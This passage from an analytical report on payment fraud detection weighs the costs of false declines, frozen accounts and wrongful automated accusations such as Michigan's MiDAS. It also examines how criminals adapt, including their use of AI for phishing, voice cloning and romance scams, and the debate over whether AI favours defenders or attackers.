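A bank that considers only its own costs will choose a different threshold. The study of BBVA's card payments valued a false positive at half of the 1.75% fee on the purchase, or about £1.16 on £132. At that cost, the bank should stop any purchase with more than a 1.1% chance of being fraudulent, which means stopping up to 91 honest purchases for each fraud. This calculation leaves out the customer's embarrassment at the till and the shop's lost sale. Compulsory refunds for scams also push banks to stop more payments, because they raise the bank's share of *L*.

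Amazon's system counts more of these costs. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, derive a rule for passing an order or sending it to an investigator:

highest acceptable *p* = 1 − (*v* × *d* − *k*) ÷ (*v* × (*m* + *d*) + *f*)

Here *v* is the value of the order, *m* the profit margin, *d* the share of the value lost if a fraud gets through, and *k* the cost of an investigation. The cost of annoying an honest customer, who may spend less in future or need a coupon, is *f*. With a margin of 10%, a *d* of 0.9, a $1 investigation and $5 for annoyance, the system would pass a $10 order with up to a 47% chance of fraud, a $100 order with up to 15% and a $1,000 order with up to 10.5%. The limit never drops below 10%, because the rule counts an investigated honest order as a lost sale, and that loss grows with the price. Butler and colleagues reject the simpler method of multiplying price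 by probability because it would send almost every expensive order to an investigator.

Other researchers choose very different costs for these errors. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, treats a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false positive, which means stopping any payment with more than a 2% chance of fraud. It describes its weights as an assumption for the experiment, not an estimate of banks' costs. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* instead gives false declines a weight of 13, on the grounds that a refused customer may take years of business elsewhere. If a missed fraud has a weight of one, a bank should stop a payment only when its chance of fraud is above 93%.

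Checking a very small payment for fraud costs more than losing the payment. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) examines payments made by AI agents, where the median is $0.007, so a $1 human review would cost 143 times as much as the median payment. Running the whole detector on the test payments cost $138 to protect $18. The researchers therefore recommend reviewing an agent once evidence against it has built up, rather than reviewing each payment.

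### Refused and delayed payments

No regulator or central bank appears to publish a false-decline rate. UK Finance reports how much fraud banks prevent but not how many honest payments they refuse, and the European figures cover only fraud. Ant has figures from its trial but did not release them. So outsiders can't reliably estimate lost sales, and even the BBVA researchers had to rely on an assumption.

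The best official evidence on delays is Frontier Economics' evaluation of Britain's refund requirement. It found that the extra friction came mainly from monitoring and questioning payments, not from making accounts harder to open. The friction affected payments abroad, suspected money mules and customers who might be vulnerable, as well as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. One provider of payments through third-party apps thought extra approval screens might be putting customers off, although its overall completion rate hardly changed over a year.

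The evaluation estimates that, after the rule took effect, there were 34,800 fewer scams per year. If delays and extra checks cost the £6 million to £25 million a year that the regulator had predicted, they cost between about £170 and £720 per scam prevented, compared with an average prevented loss of about £2,100. If interrupting an honest payment costs £5, the regulator's range also implies that firms interrupted between 34 and 144 honest payments per scam prevented, well within the formula's limit. The calculation assumes that the rule caused the whole fall in scams. It also leaves out distress, which 85% of scam victims say affects them in the long term.

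### Frozen and closed accounts

A frozen account harms an honest customer far more than a refused purchase does. *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) describes a couple in Oxfordshire who could not reach a £37,000 house deposit because the digital bank Revolut was carrying out a "routine security review". The wife's account stayed suspended for nearly three weeks. *Revolut leaves customers cut off from salary and start-up business account* (Irish Times, 2026) describes two more customers who struggled to get an explanation. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that Bank of America closed a San Diego precious-metals dealer's account with about $50,000 in it, and that he was suing to get the money back eighteen months later.

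These cases show how bad a freeze can be but not how often freezes happen, and none of the articles establishes that a machine-learning model caused a freeze. Banks also freeze accounts to comply with anti-money-laundering rules, which can prevent them from telling the customer why.

The threshold formula supports stopping a £37,000 transfer on fairly weak suspicion. Even if a one-day hold cost the buyer £500, the bank should act on any probability of fraud above about 1.7%. A three-week freeze is harder to justify. If it cost the buyer £5,000 in penalties and a delayed move, the threshold would be about 14%, and most of the protection would have come from the first day or two. The bank also learns more as it investigates, so it should need stronger evidence to continue a freeze than to start one.

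Complaints about account closures give some idea of the scale of the cost to honest customers. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received almost 3,900 of them in one financial year, 44% more than the year before, according to Today in the Markets' *‘Debanking’ complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge*. It sided with the customer in 36% of its rulings, up from less than 30% over the previous three years. But banks close accounts for many reasons besides suspected fraud, and most customers who lose an account probably never complain to the ombudsman.

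Broader complaint figures are less useful. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 32,900 complaints about current accounts in 2025/26, according to *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. From April to June 2026, half of current-account cases were about fraud and scams (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). Many of those cases probably come from victims seeking refunds, so the totals mix customers whom banks failed to protect with customers whom banks wrongly stopped.

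Regulators can reduce the harm without making detection more accurate. The ombudsman's *Bank accounts* page says that British banks should, if they can, explain why they are closing an account opened since 28 April 2026. Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026) reports that India's central bank has proposed that banks freeze only the disputed money and give the customer 20 days to prove that the transactions were genuine before involving the police. Under that proposal, a customer with ₹500 in dispute could still pay rent from the rest of their salary.

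### Who gets flagged

A given number of false positives does more harm if they fall repeatedly on the same people. An honest customer whose card fails may try another, as thieves do. Han and colleagues' set of 2,880 labelled histories included legitimate customers who behaved this way. One false decline could therefore make the next more likely.

Customers who often send money abroad or buy cryptocurrency will also face more checks, even if they have no connection to fraud. Some of these checks are meant to protect vulnerable people, but firms disagree widely about who is vulnerable. Frontier Economics found that the share of scam claims in which the victim was classed as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38% across firms. The same person may therefore get close attention at one bank and none at another.

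There is little published evidence on how false positives differ by age, income or nationality. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a fraud model for online shopping, calls for human review, ways for customers to get redress, and monitoring of differences between groups of buyers. Its model does not use personally identifying details, but that does not guarantee equal treatment, because a delivery address or type of phone can indicate income. A firm that holds no data on a group also can't easily check how its model treats that group.

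### Michigan's false fraud accusations

The best-documented case of large-scale wrongful flagging involved unemployment benefits. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find claimants who had received money they were not entitled to. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and that 93% of those in an initial state review were wrong. The state later reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

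According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS searched for discrepancies in claimants' records, sent each person it flagged a questionnaire, and used fixed logic trees to decide whether they had committed fraud. It could then seize tax refunds and wages. Failing to return the questionnaire was enough for a finding of fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals ruling in a suit by claimants. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that the agency later acknowledged that no human had reviewed most of the cases.

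One of the system's methods, "income-spreading", averaged a person's earnings over a quarter. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. The method would assign the worker $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so the worker would appear to have hidden $4,000 in those last eight weeks.

*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes, went bankrupt or still fail credit checks because of the accusations. The Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of the accused, and a court approved it in January 2024.

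MiDAS followed rules that people had written, and none of the methods the courts described was machine learning, so the case is evidence about automated accusations, not trained models. Its error rate was not unusual for fraud detection. In the Ant example, 97% of the payments that the newer model stops are honest. A bank can tolerate that if the customer only has to confirm a payment, but Michigan treated each flag as a finding of fraud. The settlement works out at about $6,700 per person. If a false accusation cost that much and each real fraud cost the state $5,000, then under the formula an accusation would be justified only if the probability of fraud were above 57%, even if the state recovered everything. A trained model with the same consequences and no human review could have done just as much damage.

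### Danske Bank's fewer false alarms

One of the most repeated claims that machine learning spares honest customers concerns Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. Teradata (2017), the data company that helped build the bank's new system, said in a press release that false positives under the old, largely rule-based system had at times reached 99.5%, presumably of flagged transactions. It said that the new models had cut false positives by 50% and raised the detection rate by about 60%. A footnote labels both of these figures "Pre-production measures", so they came from tests before the system went live.

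Some later accounts of Danske Bank's results give different figures. O'Reilly's *Danske Bank Case Study Details* reverses the original percentages, reporting 60% fewer false positives and a 50% higher detection rate. It also says the old system detected 40% of fraud. Sterne, in the Teradata blog post *Danske Bank Innovating in Artificial Intelligence*, says that false positives fell by 60% from 1,200 a day and that detection rose "to 50%", not by 50%. These differences could be due to new measurements or copying errors. Best Practice AI's *Danish Danske Bank increases payment fraud detection by 60%* repeats the original figures without the footnote.

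The table applies each account to the same starting point of 1,200 false alarms a day, 99.5% of all alerts.

| | Old system | 2017 press release | O'Reilly chapter | Teradata blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 1,200 | 600 | 480 | 480 |
| Share of fraud detected | 40% | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| Frauds caught per day | 6 | 9.6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| False alarms per fraud caught | 199 | 62 | 53 | 64 |
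| Share of alerts that are false | 99.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

In all three versions, false alarms per fraud caught fall by about two-thirds, which is a large improvement. Yet more than 98% of alerts would still be false, so a bank that quoted only this percentage would seem to have achieved almost nothing. The number of false alarms per fraud is a better way to judge such claims.

How much honest customers gained is less clear. The blog post says investigators had to analyse each false positive, and the press release describes the benefit as saved staff time, since the bank moved half its fraud team to other work. Some customers may never have known the bank was checking their payments. Neither document reports how many customers had a payment blocked before or after the change, or how much less money criminals took.

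### Whether firms subtract these costs

Firms rarely subtract customers' costs from the savings they announce. The card networks announce gross totals of prevented fraud and don't say how many honest payments were refused. Amazon's formula includes the cost of annoying customers, but Butler and colleagues present the system's business impact as lower fraud losses. The BBVA study subtracted the bank's lost fees, but not the costs to shops or cardholders. The "net benefits" in Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* also leave out delays to honest customers.

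The Ant example shows when the omission matters. The table again assumes that each honest payment stopped costs £5 and that 80% of each loss is saved.

| Per million payments | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to honest customers | £24,800 | £24,300 |
| Saving if frauds average £132 | £3,900 | £15,700 |
| Net result | −£20,900 | −£8,500 |
| Saving if frauds average £2,320 | £68,700 | £276,500 |
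| Net result | +£43,900 | +£252,300 |

With card-sized frauds, both models cost more than they save, but switching to the newer one is still worth about £12,400 per million payments. The cost to honest customers is nearly the same for both models, so it almost cancels out when a firm compares them at an equal budget. Reporting only a total such as "£15,700 of fraud prevented" leaves out that cost and hides a net loss. Whether a model is worthwhile also depends on how the firm intervenes. On card-sized frauds, the newer model would break even if each interruption cost £3.24, and the older one at 79p, so asking for a fingerprint may be worthwhile where refusing the payment is not.

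Firms could measure false declines by approving a small random sample of the payments they would normally refuse, then waiting for disputes. In the example, approving 1% of the 5,000 payments the newer model stopped would let through one or two frauds, which would cost about £200 if they were card purchases. Average scams would cost about £3,500, and a person would be deceived each time. For suspected scams, a bank could instead phone a random sample of the customers whose payments it stopped and check a few weeks later which payees were genuine.

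## How criminals adapt

Criminals change their methods when a bank changes its fraud model, since every refused payment costs them money. They can retry the payment in a different form, move to a channel or victim that is easier to exploit, or use AI to attack more cheaply. Tests on past payments may therefore predict savings that never appear.

### When an attack pays

Criminals who are in it for the money will keep attacking as long as they expect to take more than they spend:

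success rate × takings per success > cost per attempt

Suppose a thief spends £10 on each stolen card, including the price of the details and the value of the time spent using them. The average UK card fraud takes £158. If 10% of attempts succeed, the thief makes an average of £15.80 per card, a profit of £5.80. If a better model halves the success rate to 5%, the average falls to £7.90, so the thief loses money and gives up.

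Some criminals have lower costs than others, so not all of them would give up. If their costs were spread evenly between nothing and £20 per card, 79% of them would profit at a 10% success rate and about 40% at 5%. Halving the success rate would therefore also halve the number of attacks, approximately, and cut losses by about three-quarters. A replay of past payments would predict a fall of only a half, because it includes the same attacks as before. A model can therefore reduce losses by more than such tests suggest, as long as giving up is the best option for criminals who can no longer profit.

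*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models detection as a game between a classifier, which sorts cases into good and bad, and an adversary, who can disguise bad cases. Disguising a case takes money or effort, so the adversary does it only when getting through is worth more. The designer builds the classifier to anticipate this. In tests on spam email, this method beat a standard classifier that assumed spammers would not adapt. For payments, the theory implies that the most useful signals are those that take a lot of money or effort to fake.

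### Trying again

The best measurements of retrying come from Ant International. Han and colleagues examined 2,880 staff-annotated payment histories and found a distinct cluster made up mostly of evasion, in which someone changes cards, devices or timing to get past the controls. In that cluster, the next, altered attempt came a median of 4.8 minutes after the outcome of the previous payment, compared with 22.8 hours in other histories. About 96% of the new attempts were at the same merchant, compared with 71% in other histories.

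These figures do not show how fast a typical criminal acts. The researchers picked out the cluster after their model had grouped the histories, partly by timing, so it was likely to contain unusually fast retries. It may also include some honest customers whose cards had failed. The records also contain account warming, a much slower kind of fraud in which a criminal builds up ordinary-looking activity before misusing the account.

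Even so, the cluster shows how much faster criminals can learn than fraud detection systems. Criminals know within seconds whether a payment went through, while Ant had to wait about 95 days to receive 95% of the fraud reports on its April and May payments. But fast retries also leave evidence, because a burst of altered attempts shows up in the payment history.

Researchers have also attacked fraud detectors to test their robustness. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) reports a success rate of 13.6% against a system in live use. This is one result from one system, and thieves may lack the researchers' skills, but it shows that a detector that performs well on ordinary fraud can still miss fraud that is deliberately disguised.

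### How quickly models wear out

If criminals keep changing their methods, a fraud model that nobody updates should get worse. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* found this in 2018, when an unchanged model did much worse than expected on later payments. More recently, *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* tracked an online-shopping fraud system that was set to catch 80% of fraud. Its score, apparently its precision, fell from 61% in April to 19% in May. If the score is precision, the system went from stopping about 6 legitimate orders for every 10 frauds to stopping about 42.

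Criminals' new methods may not explain the whole drop in precision. Precision also falls when fraud becomes rarer, but the fraud rate would have had to fall to less than a sixth of what it was in a month to account for all of it. The researchers consider the monthly levels too unstable to compare, so they only compare models within the same month.

A model can also become less accurate when criminals' methods stay the same. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, split a public set of payments into a training period and four later periods. An anomaly detector's average precision fell by 46% between the first and last of the later periods. Versions trained on newer payments did only 1% to 9% better than the original, and they declined too. A supervised model trained once on the same early payments got no worse. Ozechi found that most of the recorded details of payments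 had shifted over time, but found no sign that their link to fraud had changed. The anomaly detector apparently lost accuracy because ordinary spending no longer matched what it had learned to treat as normal.

New kinds of fraud can also appear suddenly, as they did in the Coinbase records from *SR-Fraud*. The weekly number of frauds stayed between 38 and 90 for seven weeks, jumped to 235 in the eighth and fell to 103 in the ninth. A test that ended after seven weeks would have missed the week with the most frauds.

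Firms respond by retraining their models. Stripe announced in 2018 that it would train new models every day because fraud changes so quickly, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an e-commerce system that starts retraining whenever its main performance measure drops 5% below its last stable level. Over 90 days the measure dipped and recovered twice. Each recovery took about a week and depended on new expert-labelled cases, and the measure ended slightly higher than before. So a firm can maintain a model's performance, but only by continuing to pay for retraining and labelling. Daily retraining also can't teach a model about frauds that nobody has reported yet.

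### Moving to another channel or victim

Criminologists call it displacement when criminals give up on a protected target and attack a less protected one, so that fraud moves rather than stops. The textbook case is the move from counterfeit cards to online purchases after banks put chips in cards. In the UK, counterfeit cards now account for less than 1% of card losses and remote purchases for 71%. But UK Finance's ten-year tables start too late to show this move, because UK Finance dates the fall in counterfeiting from 2008 and remote purchases already made up 70% of losses in 2016.

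The next defence was the one-time passcode, which a bank sends to the customer's phone to confirm a purchase. Criminals responded by persuading customers to read the code out. UK Finance says they use stolen codes either to make a single purchase or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on their own phone. The customer has not agreed to the payment, so this is still unauthorised fraud, even though the criminal passed the bank's check with a genuine code.

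Passcodes made each theft smaller. The number of cards defrauded through remote purchases rose by 122% between 2016 and 2025, while the average loss fell by 56%, so total losses from this type of fraud hardly changed. Across all types of card fraud, the average loss fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. By the profit formula, thieves who take much less from each card should attack fewer cards, unless each attack has become cheaper. They defrauded more cards, so their costs per attack have probably fallen, and automation is a likely reason.

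Criminals may also have moved from breaking into accounts to deceiving their owners. The EBA reports that new types of fraud often exploit payments exempt from strong customer authentication, or rely on manipulating customers into authenticating the payment themselves. In the UK, remote banking fraud has fallen steadily since 2021, while scams were at almost the same level in 2025 as in 2021, though the pattern differed greatly between the first and second halves of that period.

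| Change in UK losses | 2021 to 2023 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote banking fraud | −£48m | −£47m |
| APP fraud | −£124m | +£117m |

Scam losses fell sharply in the first period. They should have risen in both periods if criminals driven out of remote banking had simply become scammers. Some criminals may have switched, but something else must have had a larger effect on scam losses.

Stripe's card-testing figures fit displacement better. WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman* reports that card-testing attacks have fallen 80% on Stripe while rising across the industry. The testers may have taken their stolen cards to other payment companies, in which case Stripe's customers gained partly at the expense of other shops. But attacks elsewhere could have been growing anyway, and the 80% is Stripe's own figure.

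### What displacement costs consumers

Thieves who are blocked from one target rarely move all of their theft to others. They presumably preferred the first target, so the next one is likely to pay less or take more work. Total theft can therefore fall even when many thieves move.

Consumers' own losses can rise even when total theft falls, because banks refund a larger share of card fraud than of scams. Suppose better detection prevents £10 million of card fraud in the UK, and the criminals make £1 million from scams instead. Total theft falls by £9 million. After refunds, victims of card fraud would have lost only about £200,000 of the £10 million, if the share of money refunded matches the share of cases refunded. Victims of scams got back 61% of their money in 2025, so they would lose £390,000. Banks and shops would still save about £9.2 million, after paying for the scam refunds. At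 those refund rates, victims end up worse off whenever more than about 5% of the prevented card fraud reappears as scams.

### Telling displacement from growth

A rise in fraud at an unprotected target is weak evidence of displacement, since fraud there might have risen anyway. A better test uses two comparison groups. Suppose bank A installs a new model and its annual fraud losses fall by £10 million. At bank B, which the same criminals could easily attack, losses rise by £6 million. At bank C, which they can't easily reach, losses rise by £2 million.

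If fraud at banks A and B would have risen by £2 million each without the model, as it did at bank C, the model reduced fraud at A by £12 million but pushed £4 million of it to B, for a net saving of £8 million. Comparing fraud at A alone before and after the model was introduced would have put the saving at £10 million.

Bank C is an imperfect measure of natural growth in fraud, because online criminals can reach almost any bank and some of the displaced fraud probably lands there too. If £1 million of C's increase came from criminals who had left A, natural growth was only £1 million. The true reduction at A would then be £11 million, with £5 million moving to B and £1 million to C, and the net saving would be £5 million instead of £8 million.

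Tracking criminals from bank to bank would test for displacement more directly. If a phone or receiving account that one bank blocked appeared in an attack on another bank the same day, displacement would be the obvious explanation. Single firms can't see this, but card networks and groups of banks that pool their data sometimes can. Firms could also switch on a new model on different dates and check whether fraud at other firms rises each time.

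The published totals from UK Finance, the EBA and Stripe include no comparison group. Frontier Economics' evaluation of the UK refund rule found a sharp rise in scam payments abroad, but it had no comparison group either, because the rule applied to every firm at once.

### AI in criminals' hands

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the first official count of AI-related fraud in the United States. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) puts losses from all complaints at nearly $21 billion, so the complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 4% of the total. The bureau did not record these complaints separately in earlier years, so the data can't yet show a trend.

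The true share could be much higher or somewhat lower. Losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, and the FBI takes the gap between that and $632 million as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. But the gap would be the same if most of those scams used no AI. Some complaints may mention AI only because the criminal was selling a fake "AI trading" scheme. Victims can report AI only if they notice signs of it, such as a strange voice or video. Cardholders never deal with the thief who uses their details, which may be why only 139 of the complaints concerned card or cheque fraud.

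The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the reported total. The group therefore seems to have scaled both up in the same way, which adds no new evidence about how often criminals use AI.

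Experiments have found that AI can write phishing emails as effective as those by human experts. Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to make people click a link or give away their details. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers sent people personalised emails and recorded how many clicked. The rate was 12% for a control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI wrote alone and 56% when a person helped the AI. A larger study, of 9,000 people at a university, also found that AI-written emails worked as well as those by communications professionals, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026).

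AI did as well as skilled people in these tests, but no better. It helps criminals because they no longer need a skilled writer for each victim. Personal details also seem to help. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used information from public social media and found that people were less suspicious of the more personalised AI-written emails. These results don't measure money lost, because a click is only the first step and a bank may still stop the payment.

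Voice cloning is also convincing. According to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), listeners in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time and took a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people who heard 10-to-15-second openings of scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones, though they didn't have to respond to a live caller. So far, reported losses are small for calls in which a supposed relative is in trouble, where voice cloning would seem most useful. Americans reported losing just over $5 million to AI-related calls of this kind in 2025, less than 1% of all reported AI-related losses.

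The most direct evidence that criminals use language models comes from romance scams in which the supposed partner steers the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. These operations already used language models widely, including for translation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff found victims and built their trust through scripted conversations, work that a language model could do.

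The researchers then tested this over seven days with 22 volunteers, who each chatted with a person and a language model but thought both were people. Volunteers trusted the model more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. That is a difference of only about six people, and the volunteers' savings were not at risk. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations, probably because a friendly chat contains nothing forbidden.

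BioCatch, the vendor that counted 62% more scam attempts at British institutions in 2025, also says in its foreword to UK Finance's report that phishing attempts rose 140% while malware attacks declined. It says criminals use AI to personalise their approaches and to fake video during identity checks, but its counts don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

### When cheaper attacks cancel better detection

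Lower costs can raise a gang's profit even if AI never makes a scam more persuasive. Suppose a gang has £20,000 to spend on approaching potential victims, and each approach costs £20 in staff time. One person in a hundred pays, and the average loss is £2,320, as for UK scams in 2025, so the gang takes £23,200. Banks then improve their detection enough to halve the success rate, which cuts the takings to £11,600. If the gang later uses AI to halve the cost of an approach, it can reach twice as many people on the same budget and take £23,200 again.

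| | At first | Better detection | Better detection, cheaper approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per approach | £20 | £20 | £10 |
| People approached | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Victims | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Money taken | £23,200 | £11,600 | £23,200 |
| Gang's profit | £3,200 | −£8,400 | £3,200 |

Better detection alone would put the gang out of business, but cheaper approaches restore its original profit and number of victims. The public then loses as much as it did at first, even though the banks' models are still twice as good as before and would appear so in any test on past payments. If the cost of an approach fell to £5, the gang would reach 4,000 people and take £46,400, twice what it took at first.

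Based on Gressel and colleagues' staffing figures, a gang's labour costs would fall by 87% if software took over all the scripted conversation at no cost and every worker cost the same. Banks would then have to cut the gang's success rate by 87% to keep its profit per pound spent the same. The real saving is probably smaller, because trafficked workers are already cheap and gangs may not want to change profitable routines. A gang that approaches more people will also run out of those most likely to believe it.

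AI does less to reduce a scammer's other costs. Criminals still have to buy, borrow or open an account to receive the stolen money. If an account costs a gang £300 and handles ten payments before the bank closes it, it adds £30 to the cost of each theft. If better detection closes it after three payments, it adds £100. In the last column of the table, where each victim costs the gang £2,000 in approaches, that extra £70 would add £700 to the cost of ten thefts, but the gang would still make a profit. Closing the account before the first payment clears would do far more, because the gang would have paid for the approaches and the account and received nothing.

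## Whether the record supports the claim that AI favours defenders

Banks have used machine learning against criminals for more than thirty years, so payment fraud is one of the longest-running tests of the broader claim that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Most people who debate this claim work on computer security, where researchers call the relative advantage of the two sides the offence-defence balance.

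### Who expects defenders to win

The best-known version of this claim comes from Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma* (2024). The dilemma is that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Google wrote that AI offered the best opportunity to "give defenders a decisive advantage over attackers", though success was "by no means assured". Its main reason was that every attacker already has some skill, while many small organisations have no security staff, so a tool that works like a security expert should help those organisations far more than it helps attackers. A month later Phil Venables, Google Cloud's security chief, told Cybersecurity Dive that he expected defenders to gain a significant advantage within three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

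The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more cautious claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They wrote that giving defenders powerful AI tools "often improves the offense-defense balance", because defenders can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from a scam, so they think the best defences against phishing act after the email is sent, such as email filters and browser warnings. A bank's check on a payment is a defence of this kind. By 2026 they sounded more worried. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they wrote that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance", and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies were poorly defended.

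In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, and it gave selected organisations access to it so that they could fix their own products. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the aim as "a durable advantage" for defenders, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, described it as "a permanent advantage". Anthropic's security researchers expected defence to "dominate" in the long run but called the transition "fraught", according to skybrian-links, a blog that quotes their post.

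OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes a "limited window" for strengthening defences. In August, its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) described a "growing defense gap", and in September *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. Both companies sell the tools they recommend. Their claims are also conditional on defenders getting help, since a company that expected defenders to win without it would have little reason to subsidise them.

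The payment firms BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin made a bolder claim in 2026, that prevented losses were already outpacing criminals' gains. But *The AI Arms Race in Payment Fraud* (Winokur Munk, 2026) reports payment experts' views on where banks are falling short against criminals who use AI.

### Who expects attackers to gain

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, expects attackers to benefit first. In October 2025 he, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron wrote in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI "gives average criminals an outsized advantage" by making rare skills easy to obtain. Kara Sprague, who runs the security company HackerOne, said in IT Brew's *Cyberattackers will press the advantage in 2026* (2025) that attackers had the advantage in 2025 largely because they can adopt new tools without corporate approval and testing. *Mythos and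 the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, gives a similar reason for expecting defenders to fall behind.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. In a Google Cloud podcast interview that appears in *How AI can boost defenders* (Rosenblatt, 2026), Schneier said his "long-term bet" is on defenders. He thinks attackers gain in the short term because old software is full of flaws, but that defenders can fix those flaws permanently. Daniel Miessler, a security writer, predicts that attackers will lead for three to five years, and for much longer against weaker defenders. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts that attackers will benefit first and defenders later.

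A different view is that the balance depends on how much each side invests. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe developed this idea in 2019. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that extra investment can help attackers when spending is low. A simple example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them, searching independently. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed:

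usable flaws = 100 × share attackers find × (1 − share defenders find)

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 21 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 70% | 21 |
| 90% | 9 |

Better tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help defenders who keep up. If attackers find 50% of the flaws and a company finds only 10%, attackers can use 45% of all the flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes most companies as "trailing-edge", with old software, too few security staff and slow repairs. If both sides use the same AI model, they will also tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first and is a good reason to give defenders early access, as Anthropic did.

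The pattern also varies by technology. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found that some military technologies, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker however much both sides spend. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) concludes that the advantage from AI security tools "is not predetermined" and differs between tools. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that no single answer applies to all of cybersecurity.

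### The argument from fraud detection

Google comes closest to using financial crime as evidence for the general claim, because it cites its own anti-money-laundering tool. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Defenders have more data and better models than attackers.
2. Better models catch more fraud.
3. Catching more fraud lowers losses.
4. Attackers do not catch up.
5. What holds for fraud also holds elsewhere, as in cybersecurity.

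### Do defenders have more data and better models?

A bank knows far more about payments than a card thief does. Ant International trained its model on 24.5 million customer histories, while a thief sees only whether a few stolen cards worked. In Schneier on Security's *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, Miessler argues that the side with the most context about a target will find its weaknesses fastest, which will eventually favour defenders because they know their own systems.

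In a romance scam, however, the criminal has more context than the bank. After weeks of conversation, the scammer may know about the victim's savings, family and worries, while the bank sees a transfer of about £640, perhaps to someone the customer has already paid. Even with stolen cards, criminals find out sooner than the bank whether an attempt worked.

Banks could extend their advantage by pooling data, which Google recommends for computer security. There is modest evidence that pooling helps. In the Bank of England's simulation, sharing risk scores from the central payment system raised the share of criminal accounts that banks found from 44% to 49%.

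Defenders have a smaller advantage in models than in payment data. A criminal can't buy the model that a bank trained on its own customers' payments, but both sides can use general-purpose language models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had found by May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, was comparable. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Any lead defenders have in language models may therefore last only months, whereas a bank can stay ahead in payment data for as long as it keeps its customers.

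### Do better models catch more fraud?

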